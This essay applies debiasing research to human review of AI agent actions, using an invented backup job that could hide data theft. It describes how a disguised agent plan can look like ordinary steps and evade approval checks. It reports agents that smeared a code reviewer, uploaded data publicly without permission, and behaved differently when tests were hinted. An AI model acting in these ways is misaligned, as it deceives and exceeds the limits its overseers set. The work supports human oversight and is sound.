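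Unpacking can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a patient with a fever and headache. The share who recommended a brain scan was 20% when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions, though the patient's symptoms were identical.

It is hard to say which group of students was right. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking as a way to reduce overconfidence, and a doctor who had forgotten about appendicitis would surely benefit from the reminder. But they also found that naming a possibility can make people overestimate its probability. They asked 52 expert physicians about a heart attack patient, and each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The average estimates added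 up to 164%, and all four were higher than the rates in published research.

The researchers suggest that the unpacking effect occurs because a list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and because mentioning a possibility can make it more vivid. Being reminded could improve a reviewer's sensitivity, but the added vividness would only lower their response criterion.

### Imagining that the harm has already happened

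Prospective hindsight prompts people to think of possibilities without suggesting any. A person imagines that a future event has already occurred and then explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein based a planning exercise called the premortem on this idea. In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has failed and discusses what did go wrong, rather than what might go wrong, as it would in an ordinary critique (Klein, 2007, *Performing a Project Premortem*).

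For the backup job, the usual question would be "Could this be harmful?", and a reviewer can answer no without thinking of any way it could be. The premortem version would be "It is next month, and an outsider has all our data because of this job. How did they get it?" To answer this, the reviewer has to describe a sequence of events, which is likely to include the new storage location.

Klein credits Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington with finding in 1989 that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. But it is hard to judge whether a reason is correct when the event hasn't happened, so people may be producing more reasons, or more detailed ones, rather than better ones. More reasons help a reviewer only if one of them leads to a check that would expose the real plan.

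A premortem may help partly by getting people to mention problems they already know about, rather than by helping them imagine new ones. *The premortem*, a summary of the method, retells two of Klein's examples. In a military project, a team member who had been silent until then said that the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. In another organisation, the exercise revealed that a research team would not have time to prepare its business case before a corporate review. At least in the military project, someone already knew about the problem and needed permission to mention it. A reviewer handling an approval prompt alone would not get this benefit, but a premortem could help a team that is deciding what access to give an agent.

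Klein also believes that the exercise makes teams more alert to early signs of trouble once the project is running. That would be useful for overseeing agents, since a team could imagine the theft once, before the job starts, and then watch for signs of it. But the team has to assume a theft to answer the question, so a plausible answer isn't evidence that one happened.

### Which plans would come to mind during the backup job?

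These experiments didn't involve AI agents, so they allow only a rough guess about the backup job. After the first step, reading a configuration file, most reviewers would probably not think of a harmful plan, because their only cue fits many legitimate jobs. A reviewer who knows that such files sometimes contain passwords might think of a leak.

After four steps there are enough cues to suggest several plans, but each depends on knowing something about the system.

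| Harmful plan | Steps that might bring it to mind | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking passwords | Reading the configuration file | Whether the file contains any, and where the agent can send them |
| Stealing the data | Silencing the alert, copying to a new location | What the alert watches for, and who owns the location |
| Keeping a way back in | Creating the account | What else the account can open, and who will hold its password |
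| Leaving the company unable to recover its data | Silencing the alert, copying to a new location | Whether the old copies will survive, and whether anyone has restored data from the new ones |

The reviewer may never consider the four steps together, because they arrive as four separate prompts and the reviewer has already approved the first three when the fourth appears. Whoever designed the harmful plan may also have chosen steps that bring innocent plans to mind, whereas nobody was trying to hide the right answer in the experiments on students' courses and faulty cars.

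A reviewer who thinks of one harmful plan can also stop looking for others too early. For example, a reviewer who suspects theft might look up the storage location, find that the company owns it, and approve the copy. That check would rule out the simplest version of the theft, but the agent could still be replacing the company's only good backup with one that nobody can restore.

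## Does asking people to consider the opposite improve their judgment?

In experiments, asking people to consider the opposite has often made them less overconfident and less attached to a first impression. A reviewer can use such a prompt without having a specific harmful plan in mind. It is much less clear that these prompts help people find a cause nobody has mentioned, and a demanding version can make people more confident in what they already thought.

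### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and estimated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. They answered one set in the ordinary way. For a second set, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason.

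In the ordinary condition, participants were 72.0% confident on average and right 62.9% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. When they listed reasons, they were 69.7% confident and right 66.9% of the time, which reduced the gap to 2.8 points. The fall in confidence was statistically significant. The rise in accuracy accounted for more than half of the improvement but could have been due to chance.

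Koriat and colleagues' closest measure to a reviewer's sensitivity is resolution, or how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Resolution doubled from 0.009 to 0.018 when participants listed reasons, but this could have been chance.

In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each. Only those who wrote a reason against their answer became significantly better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closer to how often they were right. Writing a reason in favour changed nothing, presumably because people think of those reasons anyway.

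Writing one reason in favour and one against also produced no significant gain, which surprised the researchers. The reasons against often only qualified the reasons in favour. A form that asks a reviewer for one reason to approve and one reason to refuse may do very little to improve the reviewer's judgment.

Some participants also found it hard to argue against their own answers. Eleven of the 66 people asked for a contrary reason wrote only or mostly reasons in favour of their answer. The researchers left them out of the main analysis, but a real approval queue would still include reviewers like them.

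In the first experiment, participants were more confident when they had a strong reason for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66), but the strength of the reasons against it had practically no effect on their confidence. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to list contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in general, while they still judge each answer mainly by what supports it. If reviewers do the same, "an outsider may own the storage" would create no more doubt than "the folder has an odd name". Listing contrary reasons would then change reviewers' response criterion without much improving their sensitivity.

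### Asking people to be fair

Koriat and colleagues concluded that extra effort helps little unless people direct it at finding contrary reasons. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared asking people to consider the opposite with asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One of its two experiments looked at how people weigh new evidence on a social issue, and the other at how they test an impression of someone's personality. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the fairness instruction in both experiments.

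The fairness instruction probably failed because people who favour their own view usually think they are already being fair. A reviewer who approves the new storage location as part of a backup doesn't feel biased, since backups do need storage. A banner that reads "Please review carefully" would give this reviewer nothing new to do.

Lord and colleagues encouraged people to consider the opposite either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. The second method is attractive for approval prompts because a reviewer who sees "Owner of storage location: unknown" might think of theft without being told to.

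### Any plausible alternative

The opposite of "this is a backup" is "this is not a backup", which doesn't name a plan or suggest anything to check. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) asked whether people benefit from considering any plausible alternative, even one that isn't the opposite of what they believe.

Their experiments began by creating a bias. In the first, students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. The firefighters' test answers showed no link between taking risks and doing well. Students asked to explain why risk-takers might make better firefighters came to believe that they did, while those asked to explain why risk-takers might make worse ones shifted toward the opposite belief. A reviewer who reads the stated task and works out how each of the agent's steps serves it may become biased in a similar way.

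Explaining a second possibility removed the bias, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first. Students who explained why risk-taking helps, and then why it makes no difference, gave about the same estimates as students who had explained nothing.

In the third experiment, 115 baseball followers estimated the chance that Montreal would win its seven-team division. Some first explained how Montreal might win, and some of that group then explained how another team might win.

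| What participants explained | Average estimate that Montreal would win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| A win for Montreal | 69% |
| Montreal, then St. Louis | 45% |
| Montreal, then Chicago | 51% |
| Montreal, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| Montreal, then Florida | 64% |

Explaining how Florida might win left people almost as convinced about Montreal as before. Florida was a new team, and hardly anyone thought it could win. Hirt and Markman conclude that an alternative has to seem plausible to help. Explaining a win by St. Louis or Chicago did help, though neither team was a favourite, so a plausible alternative doesn't have to seem likely.

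This is a problem for a reviewer, because theft during a routine backup move may well seem as implausible as a win for Florida. A reviewer who tries to imagine a theft and finds the story silly could end up just as confident in the backup explanation as before. It may be better to start with an honest mistake, such as a mistyped address, because it is plausible and the reviewer would check it by finding out who owns the address, which would also reveal a theft.

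Hirt and Markman also tested three accounts of how a second explanation works. People might average the two outcomes they have explained, they might get confused and choose an answer near the middle of the scale, or they might start imagining further outcomes. The firefighter results contradict the first two accounts. Students' estimates didn't depend on which pair of explanations they had written, although averaging would have made them differ. Students who wrote two explanations were also as confident in their estimates as the others, which suggests they weren't confused.

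The baseball results support the third account. Participants who explained a win for St. Louis didn't rank St. Louis significantly higher afterwards. Instead they moved Philadelphia up, although nobody had asked them to think about it, and Philadelphia went on to win the division. This is the most hopeful result for training reviewers, because considering one alternative led people to a different one that was correct. But Philadelphia was already leading the division, and keen fans knew it, whereas reviewers looking at a stolen backup have no standings to show them which plan is most likely.

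How considering the opposite affects judgment isn't settled, and the review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* still lists averaging and uncertainty among the possible mechanisms. The mechanism matters in practice because a reviewer who starts imagining further plans may find the right one, but if the technique only makes reviewers less certain, they will just refuse more often.

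### When reasons are hard to find

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking people for ten contrary reasons worked less well than asking for fewer. The study was about hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed ways the war could have turned out differently, and estimated how likely the result would have seemed if they hadn't known it.

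| What participants did | Average probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not learn who won | 48% |
| Learned who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned who won, listed two thoughts | 54% |
| Learned who won, listed ten thoughts | 68% |

The students asked for ten thoughts about how the war could have ended differently wrote down almost nine on average, far more than the other students, but they were the most convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt, because people who struggle to think of a tenth way conclude that there can't be many. Consistent with this, students who found the listing harder gave the actual outcome a higher probability.

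The experiment is better evidence against asking for ten thoughts than in favour of asking for two. Students who listed two thoughts gave slightly lower estimates than those who listed none, but the difference was not significant.

These results don't contradict those of Koriat and colleagues, whose participants had no quota to fill. They listed every reason they could find, which came to only about three per question, counting both sides. The danger seems to come from demanding more reasons than people can easily find. For the backup job, a reviewer might quickly think of theft and a mistyped address and then get stuck. If the form has eight more empty lines, the reviewer may take the difficulty of filling them as a sign that the copy is safe.

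How people explain the difficulty also matters. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports a similar experiment, in which people listed four or 12 ways that a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. Listing 12 increased the bias again, except among people who put the difficulty down to their own lack of knowledge, whose estimates tended to move in the opposite direction. A reviewer who can't think of another purpose for an account with write access should perhaps consider that they may just not know much about accounts.

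### Later tests on managers and on ideology

Prompts to consider the opposite have worked fairly well against anchoring, people's tendency to keep an estimate close to a number they have just seen. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less swayed by a suggested value after listing arguments against it.

*Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) tested this method online with 1,221 public managers and employees in the UK. Participants saw a number that could pull their answer up or down, then set a maximum number of days for answering emails from citizens or rated an employee's performance. Asking them for two reasons why the number was inappropriate reduced its influence. Nagtegaal and colleagues say the effect seemed to depend on the context and recommend testing the method in real workplaces.

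*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports an experiment on rating suppliers in which considering the opposite reduced the influence of a high earlier rating on some scores but had no detectable effect on others.

Anchoring is easy to target because the anchor is a visible number, so people know what to argue against. Something similar may happen in agent oversight, where a reviewer who has approved three steps may treat those approvals as a reason to approve the fourth. But a person can correct for an anchor by adjusting their estimate slightly, while a reviewer who becomes slightly less sure about the storage location still has to choose yes or no.

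The prompts did worse in *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023), a registered report. The journal reviewed the study's plan before the researchers had any results, which makes it less likely that either of them selected a favorable result. The study compared three remedies for confirmation bias with no remedy. The three were a consider-the-opposite prompt, teaching people about bias, and an appeal to social norms.

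Without any intervention, participants preferred to read information that agreed with them and judged evidence more favourably when it supported their side. The social norms approach reduced the preference for reading information that agreed with them, but there was little evidence that the consider-the-opposite prompt or the teaching did. None of the three significantly reduced the bias in judging evidence, the kind of bias that Lord and colleagues had reduced in a 1984 experiment.

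A reviewer has much less invested in a backup job than most people have in their politics, so the prompt might work better in an approval queue, but the result is a good reason not to assume so. It also suggests that reviewers' habits may depend more on what they think their colleagues do than on the wording of a form. For example, an engineer who sees others querying storage locations may start to do the same.

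### Alternative scenarios in criminal cases

In most of these experiments, participants stated beliefs or estimates, such as how likely an answer was to be right, who would win a division, how predictable a war had been or what rating an employee deserved. They usually knew what the alternatives were, and in the trivia experiments both answers were printed on the page. A reviewer, however, has to think of a possible cause that nobody has listed.

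Studies of expert witnesses come closer to this. An expert who assesses a child's statement about sexual abuse has to consider whether the event happened, somebody planted a false memory, or the child invented the story. Any of these could produce the same words, much as the same four steps could belong to a backup or a theft.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, summarise two sets of experiments on whether considering alternatives makes expert witnesses' assessments more balanced. In the first, Sauerland and colleagues had participants act as expert witnesses and gave them a letter from either the defence or the prosecution. The letters biased their assessments towards the side that had supposedly hired them.

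Sauerland and colleagues then tried two remedies, neither of which reduced the bias. One was an instruction to consider information both for and against the reliability of the statement, similar to the balanced instruction that had worked less well than Koriat and colleagues had expected. The other was to give participants three alternative scenarios after they had read the case file.

Arbiyah and colleagues suspected that the scenarios had been presented too late, so they gave participants an alternative before they opened the file. In two experiments, this made no significant difference to how people evaluated the case. When the researchers combined the data from both, they found a very small effect on judgments of the suspect's guilt. In the second experiment, the letters also did not bias participants towards one side, so the alternative scenario had no such bias to correct.

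These studies resemble agent oversight more closely than a trivia quiz does, and their results are less encouraging. Participants were given the alternatives, so a failure to think of any can't explain why so little changed. They may have read the alternative scenarios without using them to reconsider the evidence. A reviewer could likewise read that an action might be theft, agree that it might, and still approve it.

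However, the experiments measured whether assessments shifted towards one side, not whether participants identified what had really happened, so they can't rule out that considering alternatives helps people find a hidden cause. Real expert witnesses may also have stronger reasons to favour one side because, as Otzipka and Volbert point out, they often depend financially on whoever hired them. A reviewer who gave the agent the job and wants it finished has a milder version of the same problem.

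Since 1999, German courts have required experts to examine and reject alternative hypotheses before calling an allegation credible. Otzipka and Volbert think these two groups' results could mean the requirement is not enough to counter bias.

### A poor prompt and a better one

Suppose the agent moving the backup job asks to schedule a nightly copy to the new storage location. A company that wants its reviewers to think harder might add this text to the request:

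> Please review this action carefully and without bias. List ten reasons why it could be harmful, then give your main reason for approving or refusing it.

The first sentence is close to the fairness instruction that worked less well for Lord and colleagues. The second sets a quota that few reviewers could fill, so it risks the backfire that Sanna and colleagues found. It then lets the reviewer finish with a reason to approve, and most people have one of those ready. The experiments suggest a different wording:

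> Suppose this copy is not what the backup needs, because of a mistake or because somebody wants the data. Write down one or two things that could be happening instead and, for each, a fact you could look up that would rule it out. If nothing comes to mind, you may not know this system well enough, so ask someone who does.

This version asks for only one or two possibilities and doesn't invite a reason in favour. It mentions a mistake because reviewers are likely to find that plausible even if theft seems absurd. The last sentence gives them a different way to interpret being unable to think of anything. This version also makes reviewers suspicious of a request that is almost certainly honest, so a company would not want to attach it to every file an agent opens.

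Nobody has tested this wording on reviewers of AI agents, and part of it goes beyond the experiments. People who wrote reasons against their answers about the Sabines couldn't look anything up, so they could only adjust their confidence, but a reviewer can find out who owns the storage location and whether the old backups will survive. If contrary reasons lower people's confidence regardless of how strong the reasons are, as the trivia results suggest, reviewers should base the decision on what they find rather than on how doubtful they feel after writing.

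## How would the analysis of competing hypotheses work on an agent's action log?

The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) deals with a whole body of evidence, rather than one judgment at a time as a consider-the-opposite prompt does. That makes it too slow for ordinary approval prompts, but a reviewer could use it to audit an agent's log or decide on a high-stakes change. Experiments have found little evidence that ACH makes people more accurate. Working through it is still useful because it shows how little an agent's log may reveal about a disguised plan and where else a reviewer could look.

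### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer, a CIA specialist in analytical methods, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in the mid-to-late 1970s, according to *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis* (Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, 2006). He later set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). After retiring in 1979, he also wrote about insider threats for a defence security firm, according to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*. Much like an AI agent with a login, an insider has legitimate access and can do harm through work that looks ordinary.

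In the book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer complains that analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence fits, and stop looking if it does. A reviewer who checks each step against the stated task does the same. Heuer's procedure makes the analyst compare several answers at once:

1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from colleagues who have different backgrounds.
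2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including your own assumptions and anything that should be there but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
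5. Take one hypothesis at a time and try to disprove it. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if a few critical items of evidence were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

Heuer cites the Oklahoma research by Gettys and colleagues to support the first step, but he recommends group brainstorming, which did worse in that research than separate lists.

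The fifth step counts only the evidence against each hypothesis, because almost any reasonable hypothesis has many facts in its favour. Heuer compares such facts to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

### The backup job in a matrix

Suppose a reviewer audits the backup job just after the agent asks to schedule the copy. The reviewer considers three hypotheses: the agent is moving the backup correctly, it made an honest mistake such as mistyping the storage address, or it is stealing the data. In this invented matrix, C means consistent and I means inconsistent. The last entry is something missing from the log.

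| Log entry | Correct move | Honest mistake | Theft | Keep the row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it will move the nightly backup | C | C | C | No |
| Reads a configuration file | C | C | C | No |
| Creates an account with write access | C | C | C | No |
| Silences a noisy alert | C | C | C | No |
| Schedules a copy to a new storage location | C | C | C | No |
| Has not yet tested restoring data from the new location | C | C | C | No |
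| **Inconsistencies** | **0** | **0** | **0** | |

Every entry fits all three hypotheses, so the reviewer strikes out every row and is left with an empty matrix. This is the main difficulty with using ACH against a disguised plan. If whoever designed the theft chose only steps that a backup move would also need, scoring those steps more carefully won't reveal the theft. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) gives a military equivalent, in which a country that puts its forces on alert may be planning hostilities or hoping to prevent them.

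The empty matrix does show that the steps the reviewer has already approved are no reason to trust the agent, because an agent planning a theft would have taken them too. Only the low base rate of harmful jobs still favours the honest explanation, and that rate does not depend on this log.

A suspicious reviewer might mark the silenced alert as inconsistent with a correct move, and that one mark would rank the correct move last among the hypotheses. Whether the mark is fair depends on what "consistent" means, and *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) points out that ACH doesn't define it. One reviewer might ask how often a correct move involves silencing an alert, while another might ask how often silencing an alert turns out to be innocent, and the answers can be very different. Heuer's chapter does give a precise version, though only as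 an optional refinement, in which the reviewer estimates the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

### Finding a check that separates the plans

The reviewer now has to look outside the log, and ACH can help them decide where. Heuer asks what an analyst should expect to see if each hypothesis is true. A correct move should send the data to storage that the company owns or has chosen to rent, while a theft has to send it somewhere the thief can reach. Finding out who owns the storage location is therefore much more useful than rereading the configuration file. *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* recommends a repeated form of ACH to people who respond to computer security incidents, partly because it can help them look for evidence that would disprove a hypothesis.

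*Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) starts from the deceiver's point of view. Its software compares how likely each event is if a given plan is real and if it isn't. This identifies the events a deceiver must hide, those they might fake, and those that don't help an observer judge whether the plan is real. Someone stealing the backup would have to hide who controls the storage and might give it a reassuring name. They wouldn't need to hide the request to read a configuration file, because it wouldn't help an observer detect the theft.

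Suppose the reviewer looks up three facts about the job:

| What the reviewer finds | Correct move | Honest mistake | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside company owns the storage location | I | C | C |
| The silenced alert watches for large transfers out of the network | I | I | C |
| The new account can write only to the backup folder | C | C | C |
| **Inconsistencies** | **2** | **1** | **0** |

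The account's limits fit every hypothesis, so the reviewer deletes that row. A mistyped address would explain the outside owner but not the choice of alert. Stech and Elsässer similarly distinguish a fault in one source, such as a broken sensor, from a coordinated deception. One report may look the same in both cases, but isolated faults are unlikely to form a consistent pattern over time and across sources. By analogy, an agent's honest mistakes should follow no consistent pattern, while the odd features of a theft should all make it easier to move data out.

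### What Bayes' rule adds

Theft now has the fewest inconsistencies, but a ranking doesn't tell the reviewer how likely it is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, does. In its odds form it is

odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before × p(E | harm) / p(E | no harm)

where p(E | harm) is the probability of seeing evidence E if the plan is harmful, and p(E | no harm) is its probability if the plan is harmless. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, and it measures how diagnostic the evidence is.

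If one backup job in 1,000 is harmful, and an outside company is 50 times more likely to own the storage in a harmful job than in a harmless one, then finding that an outside company owns it raises the odds of harm from 1:999 to 50:999. On that finding alone, the probability of harm is 50/1,049, or about 4.8%.

Suppose that out of 100,000 jobs, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless. If half of the harmful jobs use outside storage, that makes 50. If 1% of the harmless jobs do too, perhaps because the company rents space from a provider, that adds 999. A reviewer who investigated all 1,049 jobs would find 50 harmful plans.

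In an ACH matrix with only this row, the correct move would have one inconsistency and theft would have none. Because this count ignores the base rate, theft would rank above the correct move despite having less than one chance in 20 of being true. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, say that ACH will depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. Agent oversight is an extreme case, since the honest explanation starts out hundreds of times more likely than the harmful one.

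Heuer's instructions offer a partial defence of the method. He calls the count of inconsistencies a rough ranking, says that the analyst must decide, not the matrix, and asks analysts to list their assumptions as evidence. A reviewer could therefore add a row reading "almost all backup jobs are honest" and mark it as inconsistent with theft. But that row would count as one inconsistency, like any other, when it should outweigh most of them.

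The letter I also doesn't show how often harmless jobs produce the same evidence. Stech and Elsässer illustrate this with an analyst who detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. They describe krypton as a by-product of uranium enrichment, so the analyst concludes that the country probably has a nuclear programme. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so a country with many pipelines might well produce the same reading without enriching uranium. Stech and Elsässer propose a modified version of ACH in which analysts estimate both probabilities in the fraction.

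The count also wrongly treats linked evidence as independent. If the silenced alert were also 50 times as likely in a harmful job as in a harmless one, and were unrelated to the choice of storage, the odds of harm would rise to 2,500 to 999, a probability of 71%. But a company that rents outside storage may have to silence that alert anyway, because it will send a large transfer out of its network every night. In that case, the alert adds almost nothing once the reviewer knows about the storage, and the probability stays near 4.8%. The matrix shows two inconsistencies in both cases. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH users in an earlier experiment tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent.

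How a reviewer divides the log causes a similar problem. An agent might create an account with one command or with five, and five rows would count for more than one. Otzipka and Volbert list this among the known concerns about ACH, since how people define a piece of evidence can affect the result.

Bayes' rule is hard to apply precisely because nobody knows the base rate of harmful plans among agents. Finding the outside owner would raise the probability of harm to 34% if the base rate were one in 100, but to only 0.5% if it were one in 10,000. The likelihood ratio of 50 is also a guess, so a reviewer shouldn't treat 4.8% as a measurement. But even a rough calculation shows that this finding is a reason to investigate, not proof of theft.

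Investigating can still be worthwhile at 4.8%. The National Research Council recommends considering the value of information, meaning how much better a decision someone can make with a fact than without it. A call to the person who manages the company's storage could settle whether the company rents space from that provider, which rereading the configuration file could not do.

### Weak clues

Pope and colleagues criticise the step of removing evidence that barely distinguishes the hypotheses. A deceiver will try hardest to hide or fake the strong clues, so an analyst who keeps only those may be relying on evidence the deceiver has tampered with. Several weak clues together can contradict a strong one, and a deceiver may find it harder to control them all.

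Suppose an agent's log contains five slightly odd entries, each independent of the others and twice as likely in a theft as in a harmless job. Together they multiply the odds of theft by 32, which raises the probability from a base rate of one in 1,000 to about 3.1%. The effect of finding an outside owner is not much larger. A reviewer who struck out all five entries would lose this information.

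However, a reviewer looking for trouble can find five slightly odd entries in almost any long log. If they assign each one a ratio of 2 because it feels odd, they will reach 3.1% for many honest jobs. It seems sensible to keep track of weak clues but to hold up a job because of them only if somebody has compared them with the logs of ordinary jobs.

### When the agent supplies the evidence

The reviewer in the first matrix got nearly all the evidence from the agent. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentSpy* that this is a problem even if the agent isn't lying, because an agent's log of its own work records nothing smaller than a single action. If the agent runs a script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them, the log may record one command, without the files the script opened or the addresses it contacted. A row reading "runs the migration script" would fit every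 hypothesis because it leaves out what the script did.

Heuer suggests marking each item in the matrix by how easily someone could conceal, manipulate or fake it. For the backup job, the agent's stated plan would be very easy to fake, and the name of the storage location fairly easy. The company's billing records, which the agent presumably can't edit, would be much harder to fake. In step 6, Heuer also tells analysts to imagine themselves as the deceiver and consider what they would gain from the deception and how they would carry it out.

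AgentSpy is meant to collect evidence that doesn't depend on the agent. It runs the agent in an isolated environment and records from outside every program started, file opened and network address contacted, including anything done by scripts the agent launches. Its general security rules detected four of the five categories of attack that Bühler and colleagues considered, with no false alarms in 50 runs. For the backup job, such a record would show which address the data went to, but the reviewer would still have to find out who owned it.

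Missing evidence is harder to judge. Heuer distinguishes a hypothesis that is unproven, because nothing supports it, from one that is disproved, because something contradicts it. Deception is often only unproven, because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. His example is India's 1998 nuclear tests, which came after US intelligence had reported no sign that India would test soon. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would have asked whether India was hiding its preparations and, if so, whether they could expect to see any evidence. That is easy to say in hindsight, but the question is still useful. A reviewer who finds nothing suspicious in the log should ask whether a theft would have left anything suspicious in it.

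A reviewer who took this advice too far would never approve anything, because no log can rule out theft by a sufficiently careful agent. But Heuer allows an analyst to drop the deception hypothesis after a systematic search finds no evidence for it. For the backup job, that search could be as short as confirming who owns the storage, what the alert is for and what limits the account has.

### Harm without a thief

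The third hypothesis in the matrix assumes that somebody wants the data. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that conventional threat intelligence relies on adversaries having recognisable goals, such as money or ideology, which AI agents may not have. It describes an agent that was told to get its code accepted and tried to damage a reviewer's reputation after the reviewer rejected the code.

Bühler and colleagues describe a case, disclosed by OpenAI, that is closer to the backup job. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but without permission it uploaded the data to a public website to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In another case, agents building a spreadsheet were supposed to use only local files. A fault stopped them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing service.

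An agent moving a backup could also upload it to a public site if it couldn't reach the new server. A reviewer who dismissed theft because the agent had no motive would then miss a real leak. "Honest mistake" wouldn't quite fit either, because the agent would have chosen the public site on purpose. In step 4, the reviewer could reword the hypothesis to describe the result and leave the motive open, such as "the data will end up where outsiders can read it".

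### As the log grows

An agent keeps acting after the reviewer has filled in the matrix, so an entry that didn't help separate the hypotheses at first can do so later. On the first day, the absence of a restore test fits every hypothesis because the copy hasn't run yet. After two weeks, it is harder to reconcile with a correct move. The new account might also look ordinary until the move is finished and somebody notices that the backup never used it.

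Heuer tells analysts to save the evidence they remove in a separate list. This list matters more for an agent's log than it might for an intelligence report written on a fixed date. A reviewer should reread it whenever the agent does something unexpected, just as Freund went back to an old error message when the slow login made it relevant. The reviewer may also need to add a column for another plan, such as one that leaves the company with no usable backup.

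With three hypotheses and a log of 300 entries, a full matrix has 900 cells. Few people would fill it in once, let alone after every action. Software could keep the list and show old entries again, but someone would still have to decide what each entry meant for each hypothesis.

### Deciding in advance what to watch for

Heuer's last step suits long plans best because it doesn't require the reviewer to settle the question immediately. The analyst writes down future events, which he calls milestones, that would significantly change the probabilities. Writing them down beforehand makes it harder to explain them away when they happen. A reviewer who approves the backup job might list the following:

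| What to watch | If the move is going well | If something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly transfer | About the size of the backup, to one address | Much larger, or to a second address |
| Silenced alert | Someone turns it back on when the move is over | It stays off |
| New account | Logs in only when the backup runs | Logs in at other times, or from an unfamiliar machine |
| Restore test | Succeeds within a week | Fails, or never takes place |

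The right-hand column doesn't distinguish theft from a mistake, but either would be a reason to stop the job and investigate. The list also takes far less work than the full matrix. The company could use software to detect most of these events, so the reviewer wouldn't need to remember them, and legitimate jobs could continue in the meantime.

Milestones are of little use if the harm comes first. By the time the reviewer sees an oversized transfer, the thief may already have the data. The reviewer needs to check the important facts before approving an irreversible action.

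Sometimes reviewers can also create evidence safely. Stech and Elsässer cite R. V. Jones, who wrote about unmasking deception and advised running planned experiments that force an opponent to reveal more. The company could run the backup job for one night with a dummy file and see where the file goes. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a more formal version for judging whether an agent acted intentionally. When the record of the agent's actions contains too little evidence, the analyst generates alternative scenarios and examines how the agent behaves in them. For example, the reviewer could offer the agent storage that the company certainly owned. An agent that only wanted to move the backup should have no reason to refuse.

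Such tests can catch a mistyped address, but they are weaker against an agent that recognises them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) cites research in which models behaved differently when their instructions hinted at a test. An agent that noticed that the file was a dummy might send it to the right place and wait for the real data, so the reviewer would still need to find out who owns the storage location.

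## Does the analysis of competing hypotheses make analysts more accurate?

The experiments so far suggest that it doesn't. Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls the method "a surprisingly effective, proven process", but in the few experiments that have tested it, people who used it mostly did no better than people who didn't. In *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), Wilcox and Mandel found only seven articles, describing six experiments. They concluded that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments and may make them worse, though parts of it might help. Mandel co-wrote several of the studies that were critical of the method, but other teams have reported similar results.

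The participants were analysts, students and other volunteers. None of them was reviewing an AI agent, so the results apply to that task only by analogy.

### An accident or sabotage?

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), US Air Force sergeant Robert Folker compared ACH with less formal approaches in a January 2000 paper and found that it had a significant advantage. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, call Folker's results mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another.

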